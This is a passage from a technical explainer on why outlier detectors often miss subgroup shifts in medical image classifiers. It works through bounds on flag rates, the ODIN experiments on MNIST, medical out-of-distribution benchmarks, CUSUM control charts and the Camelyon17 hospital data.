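The limit on flags has a counterpart in terms of evidence. Suppose somebody at the company wants to know whether the programme's images come from Q, meaning only handheld cameras, or from P, the mix in validation. By Bayes' rule, seeing an image x multiplies the odds of "shifted" by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses:

Q(x)/P(x) = Q(x) / (πQ(x) + (1 − π)R(x)) ≤ 1/π = 2.5

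The ratio reaches 2.5 only if R(x) = 0, meaning the image could not have come from a table camera. If the odds of a shift were 1 to 100 beforehand, one unmistakably handheld image raises them to 1 to 40. This evidence is too weak to act on because 40% of validation images are also handheld.

If the images are independent and the camera is recognisable from each one, ten images from the programme multiply the odds by 2.5 to the power of 10, or about 9,500. Odds of 1 to 100 become about 95 to 1. Equivalently, ten random images from the validation population would all be handheld only about once in 9,500 draws. The evidence is the absence of table-camera images from the set, as it was with the missing chest drains.

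The camera type may be harder to identify in real images. Suppose software identifies it correctly 80% of the time for either type. The software labels an image "handheld" with probability 0.80 for a programme image and 0.44 for an image from the validation mix. A "handheld" label multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.44, or 1.8, while a "table" label multiplies them by 0.20/0.56, or 0.36. A typical set of ten programme images, with eight "handheld" labels and two "table" labels, raises the odds only about 15-fold. It takes about 34 images to reach a factor of 9,500. Practical group tests must also learn from data which clues to use, so they generally need even more images.

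The images also need to be independent. Clinics usually photograph a patient's left and right eyes with the same camera on the same day, so the second photograph adds little information about which camera is in use. If a clinic owns both types but uses the handheld camera every Tuesday, ten handheld images in a row on a Tuesday are not evidence of a shift. Sampling over several weeks avoids this problem.

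### Group anomalies

Researchers in other fields had described sets of ordinary observations that are unusual together well before anyone applied the idea to medical classifiers. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, distinguishes a point anomaly, which is a single observation unlike the rest, from a collective anomaly, which is a group of observations that is unusual as a whole, though each may be normal on its own. Its example is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Every heartbeat includes a low value, but a low value that lasts too long is an anomaly.

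Xiong, Póczos and Schneider (2011), in *Group Anomaly Detection using Flexible Genre Models*, came closer to the idea of a subgroup shift. They call a group a distribution-based anomaly if its members are of normal types but in unusual proportions. They generated 50 groups of about 100 points each. Normal groups drew their points from three clusters, in shares that were either roughly equal or about 84%, 8% and 8%. Two anomalous groups mixed the same clusters in other proportions, such as 33%, 64% and 3%, and a third contained points from outside the clusters. Methods that estimated each group's proportions detected both groups with unusual mixes. Scoring groups by the overall probability of their points detected only the third group, because a few eccentric points outweighed any change in the mix.

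Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, obtained a similar result with a method that compares whole distributions. It picked out three groups with unusual proportions among 47 normal ones, each with about 300 points. They also created artificial clusters from randomly selected galaxies. A standard outlier detector that represented each cluster by the average of its members failed to detect the artificial clusters. Grouping images therefore won't reveal a shift if the summary of each group leaves out the feature that has changed.

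Both studies had data from many normal groups, so they could allow for more than one normal mix. But the company in the retinal example has a single validation population. If it had records from 50 clinics, it could check how much the share of handheld cameras usually varies between them. Comparing the programme with the pooled validation data would detect the difference in cameras, but it wouldn't show whether that difference is unusual for a clinic.

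### The same factor limits the harm

The argument about flags works for any event that can happen to an image or a patient. If the event has a certain rate in the whole population, its rate in a subgroup can be at most 1/π times higher. A missed diagnosis is such an event. Overall, the tool misses 16% of patients with the disease, and handheld cameras account for 40% of those patients, so

miss rate on handheld cameras ≤ 0.16/0.40 = 0.40

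Sensitivity in the programme cannot be below 0.60, and it would be that low only if every miss in validation had occurred on a handheld camera. The actual miss rate in the example is 0.25, well below the worst case of 0.40. A buyer could calculate this worst case before installing the tool, using only the reported sensitivity and each camera's share of the validation images. A subgroup this large makes a shift hard to see in single images, but it also limits how far sensitivity can fall.

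*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) applies this reasoning to evaluating models before deployment. It writes the population as the same kind of mixture, P = πQ + (1 − π)R, but leaves Q unspecified. The evaluator chooses a minimum share, and the method estimates the worst average performance in any subgroup at least that large. This is the average over the worst-performing part of the population, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

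The worst-case miss rate depends on which attributes may define a subgroup. If any selection of patients counts, the worst 40% of diseased patients include everyone the tool misses, and their miss rate is the 0.40 calculated above. If only the camera can define subgroups, the worst 40% are the handheld patients, with a miss rate of 0.25. An evaluator can also use several attributes together, or the images themselves. The method then trains a separate model to predict the expected error from these inputs, and corrects for that model's inaccuracies when estimating the worst average error.

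Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable error, and the method finds the smallest subgroup share for which the worst case is still acceptable. Suppose the retinal programme would accept a miss rate of up to 0.20. With subgroups defined by camera, any subgroup that makes up at least 60% of the validation population stays within that limit. At 60%, the worst subgroup consists of all the handheld patients and a third of the others, and its miss rate is (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.10)/0.60 = 0.20. Handheld patients make up only 40% of the validation population, so this evaluation would not support using the tool in a programme that uses only handheld cameras. Evaluators would learn this before deployment, when a detector has no deployment images to examine.

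### When the subgroup is only 2%

The limits weaken as the subgroup shrinks. The table shows these limits for a detector that flags 5% of validation images and a tool that misses 16% of diseased patients overall.

| Subgroup's share of validation | Highest possible share of deployment images flagged | Highest factor by which one image can raise the odds | Highest possible miss rate in deployment |
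|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 2% | 100% | 50 | 1 |

If handheld cameras had supplied only 2% of the validation images, α/π would be 2.5, which sets no limit on flags because a share can't exceed 1. Out of 1,000 validation images, a detector could flag all 20 handheld ones and still have 30 flags left, so it could flag every image from the programme. A single recognisable image could multiply the odds of a shift by 50, and three could multiply them by 125,000, so in practice this is close to an OOD shift.

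The limit on harm also disappears, because overall sensitivity would barely change even if the tool missed every diseased patient photographed with a handheld camera. It would be 0.882, compared with 0.897 under the same sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.75, and a validation study could easily fail to tell these apart. If a tenth of patients have the disease, 1,000 validation images include only about two handheld images from diseased patients, far too few to estimate sensitivity for handheld images.

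An outlier detector can succeed when the subgroup is small, but it may still fail. If its scores don't depend on the camera, it flags 5% of the programme's images whether handheld cameras supplied 40% of the validation population or 2%. Koch and colleagues treat subgroup shifts and OOD shifts as distinct, but the calculation suggests a gradual transition, in which the guarantee of failure is strongest for the largest subgroups.

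### What the limits assume

The most important assumption is that the programme's images follow the same distribution as the handheld images in validation. The programme's staff may have less practice than the photographers in the validation study and take pictures blurrier than any in that study. Those pictures would lie outside the support of P, and a detector could flag all of them. The tool's sensitivity could also fall below 0.75, or even below the supposed minimum of 0.60.

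The programme may instead see only some of the patients who had handheld photographs in validation, such as elderly patients. Its images would still be of a kind seen in validation, but the relevant π would be smaller. If elderly patients with handheld photographs made up 10% of the validation population, a detector could flag up to half of the programme's images. A partial shift lowers the limit. If the programme used handheld cameras for 80% of its images and table cameras for the rest, a detector could flag at most 10% of all its images, and the sensitivity would be 0.78.

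The limit on harm depends on the subgroup's share of diseased patients, which equals its share of images only if the disease is equally common in both groups. If only 20% of the diseased patients were photographed with handheld cameras, the overall sensitivity would be 0.87, and the highest possible miss rate in the programme would be 0.13/0.20, or 0.65.

The limit on flags also depends on α being measured across the whole validation population. If the detector's makers set the threshold using table-camera images alone, the detector might flag 5% of those and every handheld image. It would then flag 43% of all validation images, which is too large a share for the limit to have any effect.

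Under these assumptions, the limit can also be used as a check. If a detector flagged 5% of a large validation sample but flags 30% of several thousand images from the programme, the larger share of handheld cameras cannot fully explain the increase. Either the programme's images must differ from the handheld images in validation, or the programme must be seeing a much narrower group of patients.

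## The handwritten-digit experiment: a new digit is caught, a familiar one is not

No detector can flag more than the limit α/π, and a real detector may flag far less. In the first experiment of their 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues tested a widely used detector on the same images twice, once with that kind of image missing from the validation population and once with it present. They used MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and chose the digit 5 as the subgroup. Digits suit this test because every image's subgroup is known and a researcher can remove one of the ten completely.

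### How ODIN scores an image

The detector was ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN is confidence-based, so it uses the existing classifier instead of a separate network. Koch and colleagues chose it because it was popular and had done best in a recent comparison of confidence-based detectors.

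For an image x, the classifier computes a raw output f_i(x) for each class i. ODIN divides these outputs by a number T, called the temperature, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

The score, S(x; T), is the largest of these probabilities. With T = 1, it is the classifier's confidence in its answer, which an earlier detector used unchanged.

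A higher temperature brings all the probabilities closer together, but it can also change which of two images has the higher top probability. Suppose a classifier for three digits receives a 4 that resembles a 9, and its raw outputs are 10 for "4", 8 for "9" and 0 for "7". For an unfamiliar scribble, the outputs are 6, 3 and 3. At T = 1, the top probability is 0.88 for the 4 and 0.91 for the scribble, so the scribble looks more familiar. At T = 10, the 4 has the higher top probability, 0.46 against 0.40. At low temperatures, the top probability depends mostly on the top output's lead over the second-highest, whereas at high temperatures it depends on the average lead over all the others. That average is 6 for the 4 and 3 for the scribble. Liang and colleagues found that it tends to be larger for familiar images, and they often set T to 1,000.

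ODIN then alters the image slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the top probability. ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises that probability. Liang and colleagues found that this generally increases the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. ODIN then runs the altered image x̃ through the classifier and flags the original if the score S(x̃; T) is at or below the threshold.

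In one test, Liang and colleagues used a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and took the unfamiliar images from another photograph collection. When 95% of familiar images passed, the plain confidence score flagged 65.3% of the unfamiliar ones and ODIN flagged 95.7%. On MNIST, they used T = 1,000 and skipped the image alteration by setting ε to 0. ODIN flagged 91.3% of images of printed characters and nearly all images from a collection of other handwritten characters.

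### The same 5s with and without 5s in validation

Koch and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with the same type of network. One learned every digit except 5, and its validation population contained no 5s. The other learned all ten digits, and its validation population was the full collection. The deployment population for both contained only 5s. Each classifier got 98% of its own validation digits right.

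| | No 5s in validation (OOD shift) | 5s included in validation (subgroup shift) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Detection rate with 95% of validation images passing | 0.80 | 0.04 |

ODIN flagged 80% of 5s when the digit was new and 4% when it was familiar, which is lower than the 5% it flags among ordinary validation images.

An AUC of 0.44 means that a random 5 scored as more ordinary than a random validation image in 56% of pairs. Some of those validation images were also 5s, and in those pairs either image was equally likely to score as more ordinary. Compared only with the other nine digits, a 5 scored as more ordinary about 57% of the time. The score measures confidence, so the classifier was evidently a little more confident about 5s than about the average digit.

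The direction of this difference matters little. MNIST's official test set has 10,000 images, about 900 of them 5s. At a detection rate of 4%, ODIN would flag 36 of them instead of the 45 expected at the ordinary rate, and chance could produce that gap. The AUC is more precise because it uses every score. Its sampling error would be about 0.01, so the 5s probably did receive more ordinary scores with this particular classifier. Retraining the classifier or choosing another digit could have put the AUC slightly above 0.5. Koch and colleagues describe the result as close to chance.

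### The overlap explains less than the training does

*Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) lists 5,421 images of the digit 5 among MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9%. With π = 0.09, a detector that flags 5% of validation images could flag at most 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the 5s. No detector could therefore have matched the 80% from the OOD shift at this setting. But ODIN flagged only 4% of the 5s, and the limit doesn't explain why it fell so far below 56%.

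The highest possible AUC for the subgroup shift is 1 − 0.09/2, or 0.955, almost exactly what ODIN achieved when 5s were new. So the overlap between the two populations explains hardly any of the fall in ODIN's AUC from 0.96 to 0.44.

The rest comes from training the classifier on 5s. Suppose somebody kept the nine-digit classifier but added 5s to the validation population. In 91% of comparisons the validation image would be another digit, as before, and in the remaining 9% both images would be 5s. The AUC would be

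0.91 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.92

so a detector built on that classifier would still separate 5s well. It would be a poor bargain, because a classifier without the label "5" gets every 5 wrong. Training on 5s fixes those errors and raises the classifier's confidence, and confidence is the only thing ODIN measures. In medicine, likewise, developers who train on a subgroup until the classifier handles it confidently remove the signal that a confidence-based detector would need.

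### Whether the result depends on ODIN or on the digit 5

Koch and colleagues report that tests with additional detectors and other shifts, covered in an appendix, confirmed the finding. The additional detectors matter because a detector's performance varies a great deal from one dataset to another. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared ODIN with the plain confidence score and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and found that none of the three was inherently better than the others. A failure by ODIN on one pair is therefore weak evidence about other detectors.

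A short calculation gives a more general answer. Imagine repeating the subgroup experiment ten times with the same classifier and detector, once for each digit. Let π_d be the share of digit d in the validation population and f(d) the share of its images that the detector flags. Together the ten digits make up the whole validation population, so

Σ_d π_d f(d) = α = 0.05

The average detection rate over the ten experiments, weighted by each digit's share, is 5% for any detector. The AUCs, weighted the same way, must average 0.5. The AUC for 5s was 0.44, so the other digits must have averaged about 0.51.

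A researcher could still find a detector that does well on one chosen digit. But if a detector is meant to catch any shift, its average detection rate cannot exceed its false alarm rate. With a detector other than ODIN or a digit other than 5, the AUC might have been, say, 0.53 instead of 0.44, but no detector would have worked for all ten digits.

### Easy images and an extreme shift

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that the best models misclassify only a few odd test images and that many researchers consider it too easy for current work. Medical images are larger and more ambiguous, so the experiment's numbers won't carry over directly.

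The simplicity of handwritten digits mainly inflates ODIN's results on the new digit. Liang and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained classifiers on 80 classes and presented the other 20 as unfamiliar. Depending on the network, ODIN flagged only 19% to 22% of the new images, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.80. In their 2025 critique of outlier detectors, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of only 0.537. With harder images, the contrast between new and familiar would probably shrink because detectors would flag fewer new images. They would still flag an average of 5% of images across familiar subgroups.

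However, an experiment on easy images could understate how often ODIN flags a subgroup that matters. Liang and colleagues divided a set of familiar photographs into the 80% with the highest scores and the 20% with the lowest. The classifier was right on 98.5% of the high-scoring images and about 82% of the low-scoring ones, so the low-scoring group contained about three quarters of all errors. If the classifier often errs on a subgroup, ODIN may well flag more than 5% of it. Nothing suggests that the classifier often erred on the 5s in MNIST.

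The increase in the share of 5s, from 9% to 100%, is also larger than in practice, which makes the shift easier to detect. If half of the deployment images were 5s and the other half were the usual mix of digits, ODIN would flag 4.5% of the deployment images, even closer to the ordinary 5%.

A more serious weakness is that the subgroup is also one of the classes. Anyone who tallied the classifier's answers would notice that nearly all of them were "5", whereas a missing chest drain would not show up in a list of diagnoses. The shift is also probably harmless, since the ten-digit classifier had learned to read 5s. Judged image by image, it was reasonable for ODIN to let most of them pass. The experiment shows that a subgroup shift can escape detection, but the classifier may have been just as accurate after the shift.

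### Digits with a rectangle over them

In their 2023 follow-up, Koch and colleagues designed a digit experiment without these two weaknesses. They placed rectangles over parts of the digits in a random half of the images, so the validation population was half intact and half occluded. The deployment population contained only occluded digits. A classifier trained on the mix was 95.2% accurate on the validation population, with 98.6% accuracy on intact digits and 91.9% on occluded ones. A user who relied on the overall figure would expect 48 errors per 1,000 deployment images, but the classifier would make 81.

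The follow-up compared only group tests, but the published accuracies show that an outlier detector could have contributed little. With π = 0.5, it could flag at most 10% of occluded digits at the 5% setting. A detector that flagged exactly the images the classifier gets wrong would flag 4.8% of validation images and 8.1% of deployment images. It would be very useful for individual images but would still leave 92 of every 100 occluded digits unflagged.

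Comparing sets of images worked much better. Koch and colleagues tried a domain-classifier test, which trains a second network to tell validation images from deployment images, and a kernel test, which measures a distance between the two distributions. Both were trained on separate images from the two populations, and both reliably detected the shift with samples of 100 images or more. The domain-classifier test was clearly stronger. An output test, which compares only the digit classifier's predicted probabilities, still had low power with 500 images. The rectangles appeared on all ten digits alike, so they probably changed the mix of predicted digits very little.

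## Recent medical benchmarks: whether a better outlier detector would help

ODIN, which missed the familiar digits, dates from 2017. Researchers have published dozens of detectors since then, and some are far better at recognising new kinds of medical image. Recent benchmarks measure that progress. None of them directly tests a subgroup shift, but they show which image properties affect a detector's score, and a detector can only pick up a subgroup shift through those properties.

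### Twenty-four detectors on tumour slides, surgery videos and brain scans

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors that work with an existing classifier, using three new benchmarks built from 14 datasets. Each benchmark has its own classifier. The first classifier sorts small crops from tumour slides into dividing cells, look-alikes and other tissue. The second identifies the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery. The third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people.

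The researchers sorted the test images by how much they differ from the training images. Far outliers show another body part or procedure, such as heart scans for the brain classifier. Near outliers are closer to the original task, such as brain scans with stroke damage. The mildest category, "covariate-shifted in-distribution", keeps the same diagnoses or instruments but changes the appearance of the images. Examples are tumour slides from other scanners, surgery frames with smoke, and brain scans made with a scanner model or magnetic resonance setting absent from the training data.

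Despite its name, this category tests OOD shift. The training data excluded smoke and the additional scanners, although some of the test images come from the same operations or patients as the training images. These test images should be easier to detect than images from a subgroup shift, because the detector has not learned to treat smoke as normal.

The table shows the AUC of the four detectors that did best on near outliers, and of ODIN, which came 15th.

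| Detector | Slides, changed appearance | Slides, far | Surgery, changed appearance | Surgery, far | Brain, changed appearance | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Residual | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MDS | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

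MDS is the Mahalanobis distance computed from the network's last features, and MDSEns combines such distances from all the network's layers. Residual measures how far an image differs from the training images in directions where those images barely vary, and ViM combines that measure with the classifier's outputs.

On brain scans, the newer detectors clearly improve on ODIN. On tumour slides from another scanner, only MDSEns did much better than chance, but the researchers fitted its layer weights using examples of near outliers. A hospital wouldn't have such examples for a shift it hasn't encountered yet.

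MDSEns detected other tumour types with an AUC of about 0.99 or higher when the scanner or staining had also changed. Its AUC dropped to 0.72 and 0.74 on two tumour types prepared and scanned exactly like the training slides. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that MDSEns owes much of its success to changes in appearance, which affect the early layers of a network, where features represent edges and colours.

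In the surgery videos, MDSEns had an AUC of 0.84 on heavy smoke but only 0.46 on medium smoke. Medium smoke often appears away from the instrument. The classifier relies mostly on the instrument, so its features probably contain little information about smoke elsewhere.

Confidence-based detectors had a different problem. The classifier's average confidence in the label "grasper" was 79% on ordinary frames but 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. A detector that uses high confidence to identify familiar images would rank those frames as more ordinary than frames of real graspers.

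So the failure on new scanners is partly due to older detectors. A better detector would not help in the same way with a subgroup shift. If two scanners had each supplied half of the validation slides, even a perfect detector could reach an AUC of at most 0.75 for a clinic with only one of them.

### Why training on a subgroup makes it look ordinary

The "Invisible Gorilla" study is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the game. Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in outlier detectors, which usually detected difficult artefacts more easily when the artefacts resembled the region the classifier uses for its diagnosis.

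The researchers tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, with 3,795 settings in total, and labelled artefacts by colour in 11,355 images. In photographs of skin lesions, which are reddish, the AUC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across the photographs with ink or colour charts, the AUC was lower for colours unlike the lesions', by an average of 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones. The difference remained when the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, so it did not come from other differences between the photographs.

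An experiment on chest X-rays tested the explanation more directly. The classifier was trained to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefact was a square covering 1% of the image. Outlier detection worked better for bright squares than for dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, it worked better for dark squares.

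The skin classifier was still less accurate on images with the harder-to-detect artefacts, by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 points with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues trace much of the effect to directions in feature space along which the training images vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along these directions because large differences are normal there. When they removed the directions most sensitive to artefact colour, the detection gap between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several detectors.

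The same weighting makes subgroups harder to detect. In the invented retinal tool from earlier, for example, one feature might differ between table-mounted and handheld cameras. Its standard deviation would be s within each camera type, and the two averages would be 5s apart.

If the detector's training data contain only table-camera images, their variance is s². Handheld images then have an average squared distance of 26, compared with 1 for table-camera images. At a threshold that flags 5% of table-camera images, the detector flags 99.9% of handheld ones.

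If handheld cameras supply 40% of the training and validation images, the difference between cameras becomes part of the normal variation:

variance = s² + 0.40 × 0.60 × (5s)² = 7s²

The average squared distance is now 1.43 for handheld images and 0.71 for table-camera images. A threshold that flags 5% of the whole mix flags about 11% of handheld images. The photographs and the feature are unchanged, but the detector's training data now include this variation between images.

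### Changing the classifier's task changes what a detector finds

A detector might do better if it used a different network from the one that makes the diagnosis. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They trained networks on the same collection to recognise the body part shown, the scanner model, the type of image, or the mother's body mass index group. They combined each of these four tasks with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and trained each combination five times, for 160 models.

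The network's task influenced which unfamiliar images were easier to detect. For images from another hospital, and for lower-quality images from African clinics with less advanced equipment, detection nearly always worked best with the scanner classifier. For images of unfamiliar body parts from the original source, the body-part classifier was clearly best.

Wong and colleagues also used the uncertainty scores to decide which images the body-part classifier should leave to a person. Scores based on the body-part classifier generally worked better for this than scores based on the scanner classifier, even though the best detector of unfamiliar images used the scanner classifier. An image from a new scanner may be unusual and still easy to classify by body part.

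A scanner classifier wouldn't necessarily let an outlier detector catch a subgroup shift. In the retinal example, a classifier trained on both camera types could identify a handheld image with high confidence, so a detector based on its uncertainty wouldn't flag the image. A hospital that counted the predicted labels would see that "handheld" had risen from 40% to 100%, but it would first have to think of training a camera classifier.

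### The wrong question, and the right one

These weaknesses fit Li and colleagues' argument that confidence and feature distance are only proxies for whether an image comes from a different distribution. To test how much information the features contain about this, they also trained a simple classifier for each network on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection of unfamiliar photographs, and no detector using those features could remove that error.

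Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions also raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect cannot choose the right ones.

A better model of the ordinary images isn't always a better detector either. In one of their examples, ordinary and unfamiliar values are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual and has an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, scores larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar values happen to be larger.

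This argument applies only partly to subgroup shifts. It explains why a detector can miss a subgroup even when the limit from the retinal example would allow it to flag more. But a detector that passes a dog shown to a classifier of cars and trucks has made a mistake, whereas passing a handheld photograph is correct if the validation population includes handheld photographs. The hospital instead needs to know whether the mix of images has changed.

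A perfect density estimate would therefore not help much. In the retinal example, no photograph is more than 2.5 times as probable in the programme as in the validation population, so a photograph that is typical of the programme is also ordinary for the validation population.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues consider adding a class for "anything else" and training it on example outliers. They find that this works only if the examples resemble later outliers. The approach would be self-defeating for a subgroup shift, because the developers would have to put handheld photographs in the "anything else" class while also using them as ordinary examples.

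### Adding up scores over days

An outlier score too mild to justify flagging an image may still contain some evidence of a shift, and a hospital can combine the scores of many images. Factories have long handled this kind of problem with control charts, which plot a summary of a process over time, with limits that show its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends such charts for monitoring medical AI, to separate ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause. After an alarm, the hospital should look for that cause before deciding what to correct.

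Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, applied control charts to outlier scores. Most of the group work at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their method has five steps:

1. A network turns each image into features, and the average features of the ordinary training images serve as a reference.
2. Each new image gets a score for how closely its features match the reference. The main simulations use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
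3. The scores of ordinary images give a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ.
4. The monitoring software averages the scores of all images from one day into a single number, x.
5. A control chart compares x with μ.

They tried two charts. The three-sigma chart raises an alarm if the day's average is more than 3σ from μ, and it treats each day separately. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps two running totals:

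S⁺ today = max(0, S⁺ yesterday + x − μ − k)

S⁻ today = max(0, S⁻ yesterday + μ − x − k)

The first total grows when scores stay above the mean, and the second grows when they stay below it. The allowance k, often set to σ/2, reduces both totals every day, so they tend to return to zero under ordinary variation. A small but persistent change accumulates until one total exceeds a threshold h, commonly 4σ, and the chart raises an alarm.

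Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that takes 100 computed tomography images a day for 60 days. The clinic's software is designed for horizontal slices through the body. In the first month, 0–1% of images showed another view, and in the second month 3–5% did. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 37, then returned to its normal range, so a user might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke.

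This change would have been hard to notice by flagging single images. The detector caught 98% of the wrong views but also flagged about 15% of correct ones. The expected number of flags would have risen from about 16 a day to 18 or 19, but the daily count typically varies by three or four through chance alone.

In a second simulation, the share of images other than chest X-rays rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and CUSUM detected the change within two days. The network had been trained only to separate healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones, so it had seen no examples of these other images. In the first simulation, its training had included labelled examples of the wrong views.

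A third test added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, making up 3–5% of each day's images. CUSUM detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand. The researchers note that the children were aged up to 18 and that some of their X-rays looked very similar to adult ones. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), reports that the detector caught 85.4% of children's X-rays when applied to individual images.

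All these changes involved images that the system's reference data did not represent. A few such images can lower the day's average because each has a very different score. In a subgroup shift, individual scores differ much less, but the shift may affect many more images.

### What a control chart could add to ODIN

ODIN's AUC on the digit 5, a subgroup shift, was 0.44. If the scores were roughly normal with equal spread, the average 5 would score about 0.21 standard deviations above the average validation image, where a higher score means a more ordinary image.

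That difference is negligible for one image. But the average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so on a day with 100 images of 5s, the average would be about 2.1 daily standard deviations above normal. If σ is the standard deviation of the daily averages, k is 0.5σ and h is 4σ, the upper CUSUM total would grow by about 1.6σ a day and pass the threshold h on the third day. With no shift, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every 170 days. A three-sigma chart would have about a one-in-five chance of an alarm on each day of the shift.

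ODIN's scores therefore contained useful information, but they shifted towards more ordinary values, which an outlier detector never flags. A hospital that uses a control chart to detect subgroup shifts needs to monitor the scores for both increases and decreases.

The result is even clearer in the camera example, where the average squared distance rises from 1 to 1.43 when the share of handheld images rises from 40% to 100%. With 100 images a day, that increase is about five times the normal daily standard deviation, so either chart would probably raise an alarm on the first day. The detector itself would still pass about 89% of the images.

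### Subgroup shifts that leave the average unchanged

Changing the mix of subgroups changes the average score only if the subgroups have different average scores. More images can make a small difference detectable, but they don't help if the averages are the same.

Subgroups that are harder to classify will often get lower confidence, so average confidence would fall as they became more common. This is likely for the digits with rectangles over them. It is harder to predict whether average confidence would rise or fall in the emergency department that sees few chest drains. A classifier that relies on drains may have low confidence on some collapsed lungs without one but very high confidence that most patients have no collapsed lung, and these effects could partly cancel out.

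Distance scores can miss a large shift for a simpler reason. Suppose handheld and table-mounted cameras each supply half of the validation images. The centre of the feature's distribution is then midway between the two camera types, and images from each type have an average squared distance of exactly 1 from it. A programme could switch entirely to handheld cameras without changing the average score, however many days the chart ran.

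The same problem affects tests based on typicality. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed in 2019 to detect unfamiliar inputs by checking whether they are typical of a distribution instead of whether their density is high. An input can have high density and still be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is untypical because almost every real sequence has about 60 heads.

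A typicality test can compare the average log density of a batch of images with the value expected for ordinary images, and flag a shift if the average is too high or too low. This would catch a subgroup whose images have unusually high density, which a detector that flags only low density would miss. But if two subgroups have the same average log density, changing their shares does not change the batch's expected average. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

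In the example with equal camera shares, the detector loses the information when it turns the feature into a distance from the centre. The average of the feature itself over 100 handheld images would still lie 2.5s from the validation average, more than nine times the standard error. A test that directly compares the features of two sets of images would detect this shift easily.

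## Tumour images from five hospitals: comparing groups instead of single images

Pathologists examine the lymph nodes of people with breast cancer to see whether the cancer has spread. Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, and slides from different hospitals look different. Koch and colleagues used it in 2022 and again in 2023 to test whether statistically comparing two sets of images can reveal a change in the mix of hospitals.

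### Fifty slides from five laboratories

The version of Camelyon17 they used comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for studying how models perform when the data change. It contains 50 slides, ten from each hospital, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours by hand. A digitised slide can take up several gigabytes, so *WILDS* divides the slides into square patches 96 pixels wide. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the total as 455,954 patches.

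A patch counts as tumour if the 32-pixel square at its centre contains at least one tumour pixel. According to *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025), the centre of a normal patch must contain no tumour and be at least 20% normal tissue. About half of the patches are tumour patches.

All five hospitals stain their tissue with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Small differences in the stain and the procedure give each hospital's patches a slightly different tint. The WILDS paper cites earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between hospitals.

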